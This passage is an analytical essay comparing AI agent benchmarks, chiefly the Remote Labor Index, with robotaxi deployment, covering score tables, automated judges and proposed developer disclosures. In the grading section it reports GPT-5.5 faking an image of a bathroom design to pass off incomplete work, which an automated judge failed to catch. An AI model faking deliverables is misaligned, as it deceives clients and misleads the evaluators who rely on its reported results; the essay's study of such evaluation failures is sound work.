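*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem. It tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for money. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The team keeps 230 of the projects private, so a model is unlikely to have trained on the answers.

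The first five rows of this table come from Mazeika and colleagues and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rest come from Anthropic's table.

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best agent in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
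| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The best result rose from about 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months. Memorised answers can't easily explain this rise, so it is strong evidence that language models are gaining ability across many kinds of work. Developers could still train models on similar jobs, much as Waymo used Michigan to prepare for Denver's snow.

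As with robotaxis, performance depends on the support around the model as well as the model itself. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better support. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much the same support, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the model, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

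The index also has operating limits. It covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out jobs that require teamwork or conversations with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. For example, an agent given a complete brief doesn't have to discover an office's unwritten rules.

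How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as projects took people longer, so the time-horizon formula doesn't work there. Agents finished some long coding jobs in minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Similarly, human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only slightly more. In both fields, people may misjudge which new settings are harder for an AI system.

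The clearest failure to transfer came from the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on four older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated their success rates by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and detecting this required opening and inspecting the 3D model. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore report rapid progress that is partly due to the judge's errors.

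### What published details change

Driving also suggests that outsiders can trust a company's claim more when it publishes its mileage, how it adapted the system to new cities, and the restrictions the system drives under. The same is true of language models. For example, if the Center for AI Safety had not described the budgets and tools used on the Remote Labor Index, readers would attribute the whole rise in scores to the models.

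On one cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and an OpenAI model scores 61%, but according to a note under Anthropic's table, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. Comparing them is a little like comparing one company's crash rate in Phoenix with another's in San Francisco.

Anthropic also says that when its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model may answer it instead of Fable 5.2. A biologist might therefore get worse results than the general scores suggest. The page doesn't show what share of questions this affects in each field or how often customers reject the model's work.

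Publishing a benchmark's tasks can make its scores less reliable, a problem that publishing mileage doesn't create. Because SWE-bench Verified was public, OpenAI could find its flaws, but models could also train on it. The Remote Labor Index keeps most of its projects private to prevent this, so outsiders can inspect only ten. Giving a trusted auditor access to the private projects would allow more outside scrutiny without making them public.

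### Where the analogy breaks down

Some differences between driving and other AI work favour language models. They train on far broader data than any driving policy, and several research driving planners did better in a new city after training on more places. Language models also have more chances to correct mistakes. An agent can spend a day on a project, check its work and give it to a person who can reject it, while a car that misreads a closed lane has seconds to recover. Copying a model is also cheap, whereas Waymo needs cars, depots and permits for each city. The slow spread of robotaxis is therefore a poor guide to how fast other AI systems will spread.

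Other differences make general competence harder to achieve or check. Driving is a single task, while a general model has to handle thousands, many without an agreed standard of success. A crash is visible and usually reported, but an error in a contract or spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years.

Developers also release language models very differently from self-driving cars. Waymo took nine years to reach 15 cities and reviewed safety in each one before removing the driver. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to individuals, companies and developers in every line of work through its own platform and three large cloud services. This broad release produces a great deal of experience, but law firms and hospitals get the model at the same time, so nobody can compare how it did in the first, fifth and fifteenth kind of workplace, as they can with Waymo's cities.

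### What developers would have to publish

Developers could create such a record themselves. Each disclosure in this table answers a question that driving companies have either answered or left open.

| Disclosure | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks attempted and failed, by kind of work | Waymo publishes mileage for individual cities, so outsiders can compare its crash rates. Tesla doesn't. |
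| Results in a new setting before any adaptation | Waymo tests its system when it enters a city but keeps the results private. |
| Local data, custom instructions and engineering time added afterwards | Wayve disclosed that it used 500 hours of American driving. |
| Tasks that the developer excludes, blocks or sends to another model | California requires companies to name the roads and conditions in which their cars can drive. |
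| How often people correct or finish the work | Robotaxi companies refused to tell a US senator how often remote staff help. |
| Overlap between training data and tests | A geographic split of NAVSIM showed how much planners gained from familiar streets. |
| Serious failures, listed separately from the average | Recalls revealed the school-bus violations, which injury rates had missed. |
| Model version and supporting software for each result | Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a release dated 20 August 2025. |

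The second disclosure would best test a claim of general competence. A developer could name 20 workplaces in advance, freeze one version of its model and have it repeat jobs that the staff had already finished. The staff would judge the results without knowing whether a colleague or the model had done the work. The developer would then adapt the model to each workplace, test it again on different jobs and publish all the results from both rounds.

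Customers might object to sharing their files, but they could keep the files and release only the counts. Unlike Waymo, which can observe its own cars, a developer can't see for itself whether a customer's project succeeded. But people who know the project could judge the AI's work, and METR has already shown that such people will do this for pay.

This test would need far less data than its driving equivalent, because agents fail much more often than robotaxis crash. If staff accept 80% of a model's work in familiar settings and 70% in new ones, about 290 jobs in each setting would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing for rare failures would take many more jobs. To show that an agent destroys a client's files less than once in 10,000 jobs, the developer would need about 30,000 jobs in which it never happened.
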